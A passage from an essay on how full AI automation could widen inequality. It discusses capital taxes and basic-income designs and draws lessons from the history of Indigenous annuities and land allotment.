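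Someone who expects AI to replace their job can buy shares in companies that may profit from it, an opportunity the Choctaws did not have. But this requires savings and good judgement about which shares to buy. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, points out that Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that people can still invest sensibly when AI systems outthink them and that governments will respect private property indefinitely. Small investors would need both assumptions to hold.

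### Proposals

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit. They consider a progressive worldwide tax on capital "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme, according to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026). A tax in one country could lead owners to move their capital elsewhere, so governments would have to cooperate. The tax could pay for a basic income, and the history suggests some ways to make that income more secure.

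One option is to set payments as a share of the wealth that AI produces. A government that promised everyone $1,000 a month could fail to raise the payment as prices rose and the economy grew, as the Crown did with the Anishinaabe's $4 annuity. An automatic formula would be harder to neglect, although a legislature could still repeal it.

Governments could also give everyone shares in AI companies or public land and restrict their sale. Without such restrictions, many owners of allotted land soon lost it. But restrictions also prevent owners from borrowing against their shares, because a lender could not take them. As a compromise, governments could let people sell their shares only to fellow citizens, as Dippel and colleagues suggest Indigenous nations could let members sell land to each other.

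Payments should also be hard to withdraw as a bargaining tactic. Canada and the United States both used hunger to obtain land, and each could do so because the same government wanted the land and controlled the food. A company that employed people and administered their basic income would have similar power.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking the share of economic output that comes from AI, separately from labour and capital. Governments could also measure how long households could live without wages and how many days of work it takes to pay for a month's food, housing and energy. Wages and consumption can rise while people's alternatives get worse, so these measures might reveal a problem sooner than wage and consumption figures would.
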